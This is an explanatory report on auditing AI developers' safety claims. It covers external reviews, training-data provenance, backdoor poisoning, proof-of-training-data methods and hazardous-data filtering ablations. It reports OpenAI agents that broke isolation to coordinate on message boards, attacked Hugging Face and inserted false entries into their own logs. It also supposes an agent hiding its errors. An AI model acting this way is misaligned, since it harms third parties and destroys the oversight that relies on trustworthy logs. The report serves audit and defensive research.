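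METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight, presumably because METR considered one of them only partly addressed. Several recommendations concerned ProtocolQA because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts' score. OpenAI found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated the models' performance, so it corrected the test and ran all the models again. It also published results for a model trained only not to refuse, which helped to distinguish refusal from inability.

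OpenAI only partly addressed one of METR's recommendations, which was to state clearly what would count as High. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had registered thresholds internally in advance for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasons for them or the procedure. METR could therefore judge whether the experiments were demanding enough, but not whether the model had passed or by how much. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account. At OpenAI's request, METR made one material change, removing a reference to differences between the draft paper and the published one. METR says this did not alter its conclusions.

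The review was still worth doing because it led OpenAI to improve its experiments before the release. But it gives outsiders much weaker evidence than a claim-by-claim review with interviews and internal records. Tarn's auditor should insist on seeing the pass mark before it agrees to comment on a test.

### Reviewing a period of time

All these reviews concerned particular models. In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR instead assessed what agents inside four companies could have done between mid-February and mid-March. METR (2026) says it could state its conclusion without the caveats earlier projects had needed because of the breadth of the work and the depth of its access. METR also considers regular assessments of a company more promising than a single check when a model comes out. Regular assessments make sense for models that staff may use for months before the public does.

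A review that covers only one month soon goes out of date. OpenAI's agents began using unauthorised message boards during training in May, about two months after the review period ended, and attacked Hugging Face in July. METR wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what a company must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

Another design, which Apollo Research calls a training-run assessment, follows the development of a single model. The assessor examines saved versions from different stages of training, the tasks the developer set, the behavior it rewarded and how its staff responded to warning signs. An assessor could discover, for instance, that Tarn's agent began hiding its errors in the third week and that engineers fixed this by changing the test. This assessment is less useful for checking what staff do with the model after training, so a large developer would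 probably need the periodic review as well.

### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

After an incident, an auditor has to establish what happened before it can judge any claim about why. METR outlined such an investigation in July 2026. According to The Decoder, METR proposed that investigators should first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They should then determine whether particular training had reinforced the behavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR acknowledged that the investigation could take weeks or months.

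The investigation that METR and Redwood Research carried out at OpenAI was smaller, with three people on site for six days in all. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven agreed questions, which concern the models involved, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between the agents, and whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behavior. OpenAI requested the last question. It also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the earlier message boards and a compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after July 13. The investigation also did not cover the causes in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or OpenAI's planned fixes.

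OpenAI gave the investigators about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board, which made up more than 70,000 messages and files. It also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models through its API.

The way OpenAI selected the transcripts limited what the investigators could learn from them. On the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how the attack took place but not what share of the agents joined in. The investigators asked how OpenAI had built the dataset and reported its gaps. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some of them duplicates of the first set, from a simple search for agents that had used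 the main board. As a result, the investigators substantially expanded and revised their report.

They also checked whether the new set was complete by picking 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Some transcripts had parts missing, which reduced the share of activity they could see to a little over 90%. Any auditor can use this check, but even if all 100 messages had matched, the sample alone could not have ruled out that up to 3% of the messages came from agents outside the set.

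The agents had also tampered with the evidence. At least 7% of the transcripts contained false entries that agents had inserted, although all the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments. The investigators looked for subtler tampering and found none, but could not rule it out. Auditors usually trust logs more than people's memories, which makes sense only if whoever is under investigation can't write to the logs. METR has since argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as security-critical infrastructure.

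The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, took part in the message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how an automated scorer would grade them. The investigators' confidence in these findings is reasonable given how they checked the data, but they had no access to the main model involved and relied on OpenAI's attestation that nobody had redacted the transcripts. They also did not see OpenAI's own report before it came out or confirm its claims, so the two reports do not independently confirm each other.

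### Using AI to read the evidence

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, and a token is roughly three-quarters of a word. If the average transcript was two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read one and 65 working years to read the full set. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. They say they could not have done the work in the time they had without the agents.

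The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an analysis agent didn't make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive, and a second agent asked to review the case suggested that the first had overstated the problem. The investigators tried to check the results by hand, but often couldn't follow a message or an agent's report without a lot of context. They think a sensible human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, and they expect that others remain.

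GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators did not see it lie to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have been a better choice if OpenAI's security rules had allowed it, although two companies' models may share some weaknesses.

Tarn's auditor will face the same problem with 400,000 sessions of logs. Before it relies on an AI reader, it should plant sabotage in copies of the logs and measure how much of it the AI finds. It should also have people read a random sample of the sessions the AI marked as harmless. If they read 60 and find nothing wrong, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of those sessions contain something a careful person would catch. That could still be thousands of sessions, so people should also read every session behind a critical finding. The auditor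 should keep the AI's instructions, version and raw answers in the audit file, because a second auditor can't repeat the analysis without them.

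## Checking where training data came from

Tarn also claims that it removed hazardous biology texts from the training data, that it never trained its models on the questions in its safety tests, that it obtained the data lawfully and that nobody tampered with it. Tests of the finished model might disprove some of these claims but can't confirm any, so the auditor has to examine the data's provenance, meaning where it came from and what Tarn did to it at each step.

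The auditor can check that the data were lawfully obtained by asking how Tarn got each source. The claims about biology texts and test questions are harder to check because the auditor must confirm that something is absent. A folder left out of the records could contain the forbidden texts, so the auditor needs a complete record of the training data. Tampering is hard to detect because a poisoned document may look ordinary. An attacker might publish web pages that pair a rare phrase with bad instructions, so that a model trained on them misbehaves whenever the phrase appears (a "backdoor"). Tarn's staff could follow their collection and filtering procedures exactly and still include those pages.

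"Removed hazardous biology texts" is also too vague to check. It could mean that Tarn deleted the papers on a list, or everything an automatic filter scored above some threshold. Tarn may also have deleted them only from the data for the first and largest stage of training. A better claim would be: "Filter version 3.1 removed every document scoring above 0.8 from all data used to train model 4.2, including data used after the main training run." Finding out whether the removal changed what the model can do requires separate experiments.

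### The records to ask for

| Record | What it should contain | How it can be incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| Source list | Every website, seller, partner and user database that supplied data | It may name a ready-made collection without that collection's own sources |
| Licences and contracts | What Tarn may do with each source | The seller may not have owned the rights |
| Crawl logs | Which pages Tarn's crawler fetched, when, and what each site then allowed | They leave out pages that Tarn got from someone else's crawl |
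| Filter records | The version and threshold at each stage, and what the filter removed | Engineers may have exempted a source, or unreadable files may have passed straight through |
| Fingerprints | A hash of each shard (one of the files into which Tarn splits its data) | A hash can reveal later changes but not whether the file was clean to begin with |
| Training-order log | Which shards the model read at which step | It may omit a restart after a crash |
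| Post-training data | The examples, ratings and tasks used after the main run | Another team may keep them in a different system |
| Synthetic data records | Which model wrote each text, and on what instructions | Nobody at Tarn may know what that model trained on |

The last row matters for the biology claim. If Tarn removes papers on dangerous viruses and then trains on text written by a model trained on them, that text may reintroduce some of their content.

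Outsiders have examined licences particularly closely. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, containing 1,858 datasets, back to their origins. They looked for the licence each dataset's creator had given the data itself, not the code published with it, and used the strictest where several applied. More than 70% of the licences for popular datasets on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub were "unspecified". Of the Hugging Face licences they analysed, 66% belonged in a different category of permitted use from the one shown on the site. The site's label was often more permissive than the creator had intended, so a company that relied on it in good faith could still break the creator's terms.

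Even after this work, about 30% of the licences remained unspecified. The collections were public and dated from 2023, so the figures don't measure how well a frontier developer documents the data it buys. But they suggest that Tarn's auditor should trace a sample of licences back to the original creators, and should expect to report some as untraceable. Mahari and colleagues also warn that a creator's licence is useful only if the creator held rights in the material, which somebody has to check case by case.

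### What public summaries disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls its form for this summary a "common minimal baseline". Developers use the form to give general information about themselves and the model, describe their data sources (public and private datasets, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data), and explain how they respected limits on data mining and removed illegal content. The summary covers every stage of training, including post-training, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

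The form leaves out much of what an auditor would need. Developers must name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by amount of content (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI companies get new EU template to disclose content used for training*). If Tarn scraped two million domains, it would name 200,000 and leave out 1.8 million, probably including any small site with instructions for growing a dangerous virus. Smaller companies name only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a developer gets a private dataset from a third party and the rightsholders haven't commercially licensed it, the developer must name it only if its use is already publicly known. Under the law, the summary is also meant to be broad rather than technically detailed, so it probably won't include filter thresholds or file fingerprints.

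In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for published summaries of training content and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They found four from smaller developers and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. The best summary, for the Swiss model family Apertus, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Microsoft's document earned a D and an F, partly because Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws. Enforcement began only in August 2026, and older models have until August 2027, so the large developers may have done better since.

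Those grades apply only to the documents, and a clear and complete summary may still be false. It may also describe only the latest stage of a model's history. Hugging Face's summary for SmolLM3-3B got a B+ even though it omitted details of the earlier model the company had built on. Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether the law required those details.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data. Mondaq's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* lists the summary's 12 required items, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, whether it cleaned them and when it first used them. Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI asked a federal appeals court on November 18 to reverse a judge's refusal to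 temporarily block enforcement of the law against the company, and that the court had published no decision by November 28.

A public summary is mainly useful to an auditor as a second list to compare with Tarn's internal one. If the summary mentions user data and the internal list doesn't, one of them is wrong. The summary will be less helpful for understanding why Tarn made its choices. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that laws requiring dataset transparency don't reveal the practices, standards and reasons that shape AI systems. For instance, a summary might mention that Tarn filtered its data but not why engineers set the threshold at 0.8 when 0.6 would have removed more.

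### Do the records add up?

The auditor first checks whether the listed data can account for the computing power Tarn used. As a rule of thumb, training a standard model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training data. If Tarn's model has a trillion parameters and the listed data come to 20 trillion tokens, training should have taken about 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the computing records show 1.35 × 10²⁶, the difference would be enough to train on another 2.5 trillion tokens. Tarn may have restarted the run after a crash or trained on some data twice, so the auditor should ask which jobs account for the excess.

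*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using network taps to capture a data centre's activity, and later checking random samples of that activity against records the developer committed to in advance. The aim is to get computing records that don't depend on the developer's staff.

But such comparisons will not reveal a small addition to the training data. Ten thousand scientific papers of 10,000 tokens each come to 100 million tokens. Training on them once would take about 0.0005% of the computation in Tarn's run, which is far less than the ordinary uncertainty in the estimate.

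### Running the filter again

Next, the auditor takes documents from the raw, unfiltered data, runs the stored version of the filter on them and compares the results with what Tarn kept. A random sample of ten thousand documents would probably reveal a whole source that had skipped the filter. It might not reveal a changed threshold, because few documents score near the threshold, so the auditor should add some that do.

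If the decisions match, Tarn used the filter it said it used. That doesn't show that the filter works, since a second run will miss the same texts as the first. To measure how much it misses, biologists could collect 500 hazardous texts of the kind Tarn means to exclude, including translations, poor scans and reworded versions. If the filter catches 475 of them, it misses 5%. If the raw data contained 200,000 such texts and the 500 were typical of them, about 10,000 would still be in the training data.

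### Searching what remains

Suppose Tarn kept a billion documents. A biologist reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds nothing hazardous. By the rule used earlier for clean test runs, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 3,000, or 0.1%, are hazardous. With a billion documents, that could still leave up to about a million hazardous ones.

If 10,000 hazardous documents remained, as in the filter example, a random sample of 3,000 would have only about a 3% chance of including one. To rule out 10,000 or more with 95% confidence, an auditor would have to sample roughly 300,000 documents and find none that were hazardous. At five minutes each, reading them would take one biologist 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to find rare problems, though it works well for common ones, such as a broken filter.

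The auditor therefore has to look where hazardous texts are likely to be. If all 10,000 are among a million life-science documents, they make up 1% of that group, and a random sample of 3,000 would include about 30. It would be almost impossible to miss them all. The biologist should also read documents that scored just below the filter's threshold.

A computer can search all one billion documents for particular items, such as the titles and distinctive passages of known hazardous papers. It should look for near-copies as well as exact ones, because an exact search misses a passage if even one comma has changed. Searching by meaning can find some translations and paraphrases. The auditor can search for the questions in Tarn's safety tests in the same way.

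A targeted search finds only what someone thought to look for, and it may miss papers that are harmless separately but dangerous in combination. The auditor should therefore describe its search list in the report, at least in general terms, along with the result. The list may be too dangerous to hand over, so the mutual privacy problem arises here too. Lawfare describes how the non-profit OpenMined, the British AI Security Institute and Anthropic demonstrated code that both sides can inspect before it runs. Such code could let the auditor search Tarn's data without either side seeing the other's material.

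### Asking the model what it remembers

The auditor can also give the model the opening of a paper that Tarn says it removed. If the model reproduces the next several paragraphs word for word, it was almost certainly trained on a copy of the paper or a long quotation from it. If it doesn't, the auditor has learned little, because models can't reproduce most of the text they were trained on.

Statistical tests can detect fainter traces of training data. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares suspect texts with texts the model is known not to have trained on. It then picks out the suspect texts that were probably used in training, while limiting the share of false identifications. If an auditor sets the limit at 5% and the method picks out 200 papers, the auditor should expect no more than about ten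 to be wrong. The comparison texts have to resemble the suspect ones, or the test may pick up differences in date or style instead. A test that identifies nothing doesn't prove that the suspect texts weren't used in training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists verifying that a model did not train on a given dataset as a problem for future research.

### Proving that a dataset produced a model

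All the searches of Tarn's files have a common weakness, which is that Tarn chose the files. A dishonest developer could train on one dataset and show the auditor a cleaner one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, called the task of ruling this out "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed a way to do it:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a hash of every item of data and combines them all, with a random number, into a single code. This code fixes the model's starting weights and the order in which it reads the data.
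2. The developer saves checkpoints as it trains, then gives the auditor the data, code, settings and checkpoints.
3. The auditor recalculates the code. Changing even one character in one document would produce a completely different order, so the developer can't swap in a cleaner dataset afterwards and keep the old order.
4. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint has "memorised" the data that supposedly came just before it.
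5. The auditor repeats the training for any suspicious stretch and compares the resulting weights.

The fourth step checks whether a checkpoint has memorised its supposed training data. A model's memorisation of a document is its average loss on documents it hasn't seen minus its loss on that document, where loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation jumps right after the model trains on a document, then gradually falls. If a checkpoint doesn't show this jump for its supposed training data, it probably wasn't trained on them.

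The new checks take about 1.3% of the computation used for the original training if the auditor tests 1% of the data. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computation. Choi and colleagues tried the method on GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, and on published checkpoints of other models with up to a billion parameters.

They also attacked their own scheme. In one attack, the developer joins the start of one training run to the end of another to hide the data used early in the second run. This causes a sudden jump in the weights. A developer can smooth the jump by inventing checkpoints in between, but these fail the memorisation test. The test is also good at detecting when a developer leaves out data it claims to have used.

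Secretly adding data is the attack that matters most for the biology claim. The memorisation test can't detect it, because the auditor doesn't know which extra documents to test. When Choi and colleagues added 5% of computer code to one stretch of training, the weights changed by a suspicious amount, and repeating the stretch confirmed the suspicion. But they accept that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would go undetected, and that their method can't yet detect backdoors or copyright violations. The method also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance because the model produces much of it during training. This is a serious gap for auditing AI agents, since developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to train them.

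### What researchers have shown since

*PoTS* (2025) describes a check on individual training steps, meant to catch a backdoor during training. In its tests, the check made attacks much less successful even when up to 10% of the data was poisoned. A real attacker may need to poison a far smaller share, because research cited in *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that poisoning takes a nearly constant number of samples, however large the dataset.

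Liu and Sharma's own system is the most practical so far. During training, it adds a signed record of each update to a chain. Each record contains a fingerprint of the weights before and after the update and a hash of the data. The system replays a random 1% of the updates to check that the declared data produced the change. Anyone with the record can then ask whether a particular text was in the training data. Training took up to 19% longer and used up to 11% more memory. The largest model they tried had 2.02 billion parameters, and Tarn's trillion-parameter model would be about 500 times as large.

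They report near-certain detection of undeclared data in any amount large enough for effective poisoning, but they spread the extra data evenly through training. Replaying 1% of updates has a 95% chance of hitting at least one of 300 that a developer has tampered with, but only a 1% chance of catching a few hundred poisoned documents packed into a single update. The system also assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the program that keeps the record, even though it runs on the developer's own machines. And because the system matches exact text, a paraphrase of a forbidden paper would pass.

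A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove the need to trust that program or show anyone the data. But proving even a single answer from a model takes a lot of computation, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training takes much more, because training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a fairly small image model. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps of Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run would take about six months.

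Liang and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a finished model's test scores instead of its training. The developer first commits to the model, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model scores on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters. This could be very useful for confirming test results without seeing the weights, but it doesn't show where the training data came from, because many different datasets could lead to the same score. A paper with "proof of training" in its title could prove either the training or the scores, so it is worth checking which.

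Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof that a model came from a public starting model, a declared training program and a dataset that an auditor can inspect. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), fine-tuning is easier to prove because only a small added part of the model changes. The proof doesn't cover the data used to train the starting model. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) argues that such methods can work at frontier scale, but nobody has yet demonstrated one at that scale.

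Even a perfect proof would show only that Tarn's model was trained on a particular set of files. Someone would still have to search those files for hazardous papers and find out who owned them.

Before training its next model, Tarn should calculate the fingerprints, give them to the auditor, and fix the data order. It can't do this convincingly afterwards. For the model Tarn has already trained, the auditor can search the files and rerun the filter but has to rely on Tarn's attestation that these were the files it used. The auditor might then write: "We found none of our 500 listed texts in the files that Tarn says it used for training. We did not verify that the model trained on no other data."

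## Checking ablation experiments and judging whether auditors can oversee training data

Suppose the auditor confirms that Tarn's filter removed the hazardous biology texts. The model could still have learned the same facts from documents that passed the filter. Developers test whether the removal made a difference by running an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and compares the results with and without it. Tarn would train two models identically, except that the hazardous texts would be left out of one model's training data, and then give both the same questions about dangerous viruses. If the filtered model did much worse on those questions and just as well on everything else, the filter would have worked as intended.

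Outsiders rarely run ablation experiments. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, told Fortune (2025) that the work is too expensive and slow for most academic and non-profit groups, and that AI companies are "incredibly secretive" about how they train their models. An auditor will therefore usually have to judge an experiment that the developer designed, ran and paid for.

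### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed public example is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which was Biderman's idea. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more instructional and specialist material. The team trained one model on all the data and the others on filtered versions.

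To build the filter, the researchers had a language model pick out key terms from 24,453 documents on biology related to bioweapons. The strict version of the filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in the final one. A milder version sent those documents to a second model, which let almost half of them through in the final stage. Even the most compute-intensive version added less than 1% to the training computation. The filtered models trained twice on a little of their remaining data, so that every model trained on the same number of tokens.

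The tests came from WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a bioweapon maker would need. Each question has four answers, so random guessing would score 25%, but always picking the longest answer in the original set would score 46%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability it assigned to each answer separately.

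| Test | No filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice (868 questions) | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately (1,076 questions) | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

When the researchers scored the answers separately, the filtered model did no better than guessing. The unfiltered model hadn't learned much either, because they had trained it only until it scored 50% on the original question set. A frontier model has learned far more biology and may be better at inferring a missing fact from what remains.

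O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the hazardous documents. The filtered models substantially resisted this for up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful text.

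The filter failed when the researchers supplied the information in the prompt. They gave the models 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, each with the relevant abstract, and filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from using the abstract, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and the abstract. The researchers point out that if a model can find a paper with a search tool, a person with the same tool probably could too, so the model adds less danger in that case. Still, Tarn could cite a result like this only to support a claim that its model doesn't know something, not a claim that its agents can't help somebody who already has the papers.

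### Other experiments with filtering

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic also tested filtering, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. They trained pairs of models with and without text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering lowered the score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on general tests. They summarize this as a 33% reduction "relative" to guessing, because the unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above the 25% expected from guessing and filtering removed 2.9 of those points. The calculation is correct, but a safety case that quoted only the 33% would make a small change sound large. The researchers left it to future work to test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

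*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested hiding individual words in training data instead of deleting whole documents. One reason to do this is that a short passage in a harmless document can evidently teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up some French from English documents that contained a few French phrases. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medical knowledge, a safe substitute for weapons knowledge, out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. With individual words hidden, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents deleted, it did as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a 30th. Both methods worked better on larger models.

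How much fine-tuning a model needs to make up for filtered training data depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found in *DETER* that a filtered model with a billion parameters needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, perhaps ten long articles, to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered one. When they also trained the model at intervals to get the removed documents wrong, it needed about 20 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues used 3,000 times as many tokens as the 100,000 in *DETER*, but they tested whether a larger model could answer questions on a different subject. A developer's claim that a model is "resistant to fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the developer says what it measured.

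Neither result should reassure a developer whose weights have leaked. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences. They could restore the lost ability with at most about $80 of computing time, even in their largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. They also estimate that undoing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable texts and the skill to use them. Obtaining the texts may be harder, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce.

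Filtering training data doesn't always work. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a study in which one version of filtering was ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to the paper, the documents developers publish with their models often leave out how much data they filtered, which makes results hard to compare.

### What to ask about an ablation

The auditor should first check that Tarn changed only one thing. This is difficult because something has to replace the deleted text. For one of its filtered models, *Deep Ignorance* used scientific documents that had passed the second model's screening. The filtered model scored 34.0% on hazardous multiple choice, against 43.0% for the unfiltered model, but it also scored 54.1% against 47.1% on a reading test unrelated to biology. The 7-point gain on the unrelated test is not much smaller than the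 9-point drop, so the replacement text, or luck in training, evidently mattered as well as the filtering.

The two models should also have had equal amounts of training. If Tarn deleted 8% of its data and trained on the rest once, the filtered model would have had 8% less training and might do slightly worse at everything. O'Brien and colleagues avoided this by repeating some data, and Chen and colleagues by drawing the filtered data from a larger pool. Auditors should be able to tell from the training logs what Tarn did.

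Two models trained on identical data will get somewhat different scores if they start from different seeds (the numbers that set a model's random starting weights). Tarn should therefore train each version several times. The published list of models from *Deep Ignorance* has only one for each filter setting. This would normally be a serious weakness, but *Deep Ignorance* reports scores for four filtered models, and all four did worse than the unfiltered one on both hazardous tests, so a single lucky run is an unlikely explanation. The filtered models' scores were too close together to show which filter was best. Papers may also repeat only the part of an experiment that takes less compute. Glarou and Jaggi averaged their results over three seeds, but only for the fine-tuning.

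The source of the test questions also matters. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter's key terms came from documents that the WMDP team had collected alongside its questions, so the filter may remove what the test covers better than it removes other dangerous knowledge. Tarn's auditor should bring new questions from biologists who haven't seen the filter, and should look at the results for each subject separately. Maiwald and colleagues found that most of the loss in their largest model came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses. The model lost almost none of its ability to predict the effects of mutations in the family that includes influenza.

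The auditor should then look for experiments that Tarn left out. Both 2025 teams reported failures. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on deliberately false biology texts, which often raised their scores on hazardous questions. At Anthropic, adding the classifier that had looked best in early tests produced a filter that slightly increased hazardous knowledge. A company could easily omit results like these. If Tarn tried 20 useless filters, the chance that at least one would show a statistically significant drop by luck is about 40%. To find missing runs, the auditor can compare the reported runs with the computing records, as with other tests.

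A result on a small model may not hold for a large one. In the protein experiments, filtering made a significant difference to predicting the effects of mutations only in the two largest models. Someone who tested only models with up to 150 million parameters would have concluded that the filter had no effect on that task. So far the effect has usually grown with model size, which is encouraging, but nobody has published such a comparison for a model as large as Tarn's. *Open Technical Problems* also treats it as an open question whether a model can develop dangerous abilities from harmless data alone.

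Tarn also shouldn't support a claim about behavior with evidence about knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Two other teams had found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate. A successful biology ablation is therefore poor evidence that removing stories about deceptive AI would make Tarn's agents honest.

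Finally, somebody other than Tarn should try to restore the ability. They could fine-tune the filtered model, give it relevant papers or let it search the web, and report how much money and data they used. The claim could then be specific, for example that $10,000 of computing and 1,000 public papers did not raise the filtered model's score to that of the unfiltered one.

### A drop from 40% to 34%

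Suppose Tarn's unfiltered model answers 40% of 200 hazardous questions correctly and the filtered one answers 34%. Tarn calls this a 6-point improvement in safety. It could even call the drop a 40% reduction in performance above guessing, since the unfiltered model beat guessing by 15 points.

If the auditor treats the two sets of answers as independent samples, the standard error of the difference (its typical error due to chance) is

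√(0.40 × 0.60 / 200 + 0.34 × 0.66 / 200) ≈ 0.048, or 4.8 points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the result, so it runs from about −3 to 15 points. Because the interval includes zero, the ablation does not show an effect, but it doesn't show that the filter is useless either, since a true drop of 10 points would also fit. Tarn would need about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 6 points. For *Deep Ignorance*, the same calculation gives intervals of 3 to 12 points for the drop on the multiple-choice version and 8 to 16 for the drop on the other, so chance in the selection of questions probably doesn't explain those drops.

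The auditor can often estimate the difference more precisely by asking for both models' answers to each question, because both took the same test. Suppose the unfiltered model got 20 questions right that the filtered model got wrong, and the reverse happened on eight. The difference is still 6 points, but the interval is now about 1 to 11, which is some evidence of an effect. If the numbers were 40 and 28 instead, Tarn's summary would look the same, but the interval would be −2 to 14.

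None of these intervals accounts for differences between training runs. If two unfiltered models with different seeds scored 40% and 35%, a gap of 6 points between one filtered and one unfiltered model would be weak evidence that filtering had an effect, however many questions the test included.

### When retraining costs too much

Training Tarn's model took 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations, and Tarn's hardware can perform about 3 × 10²⁶ a year. Training the same model on unfiltered data would occupy all of that hardware for more than five months. No auditor could insist on one such run, let alone several with different seeds, so Tarn and the auditor need substitutes that use less compute.

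The simplest option is a set of small proxy runs. Training one model of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* took about 3 × 10²² operations, which would cost roughly $100,000 at the prices and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assume. Three filtered and three unfiltered models would together use about 0.14% of the computation in Tarn's main run. The models must be large enough to do the test, however. Rathi and Radford found their smaller ones too weak to give any useful signal on question-and-answer tests. Tarn should also train models of several sizes, so that the auditor can see whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studies filters for poor-quality text, not hazardous text, but it finds that with enough computation the best filter may be no filter, which is a reason not to rely on results from one size.

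Saved checkpoints allow a comparison on the real model. Tarn could return to a checkpoint from just before the last tenth of training and complete that stage with and without the hazardous texts. Each version would take a tenth of the compute of a full run. If the model had already seen similar texts, however, the comparison would measure only the effect of seeing more of them. Without retraining, the auditor can also test successive checkpoints to find when hazardous knowledge appeared, then read the data the model trained on just before that.

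Before training, a developer could design a model so that it can later be compared with and without knowledge of particular subjects. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, GRAM, that stores knowledge of subjects such as virology in separate parts of the model, which the developer can later delete. In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a part worked about as well as never training on the subject. Keeping or deleting each of four such parts gives 16 versions to compare from one training run. Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text, not what they could help somebody do.

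Data-attribution methods estimate which training documents contributed to a particular answer. One of them, the influence function, estimates how the model's error on a test question would change if a training document counted slightly more:

influence ≈ −g(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(document)

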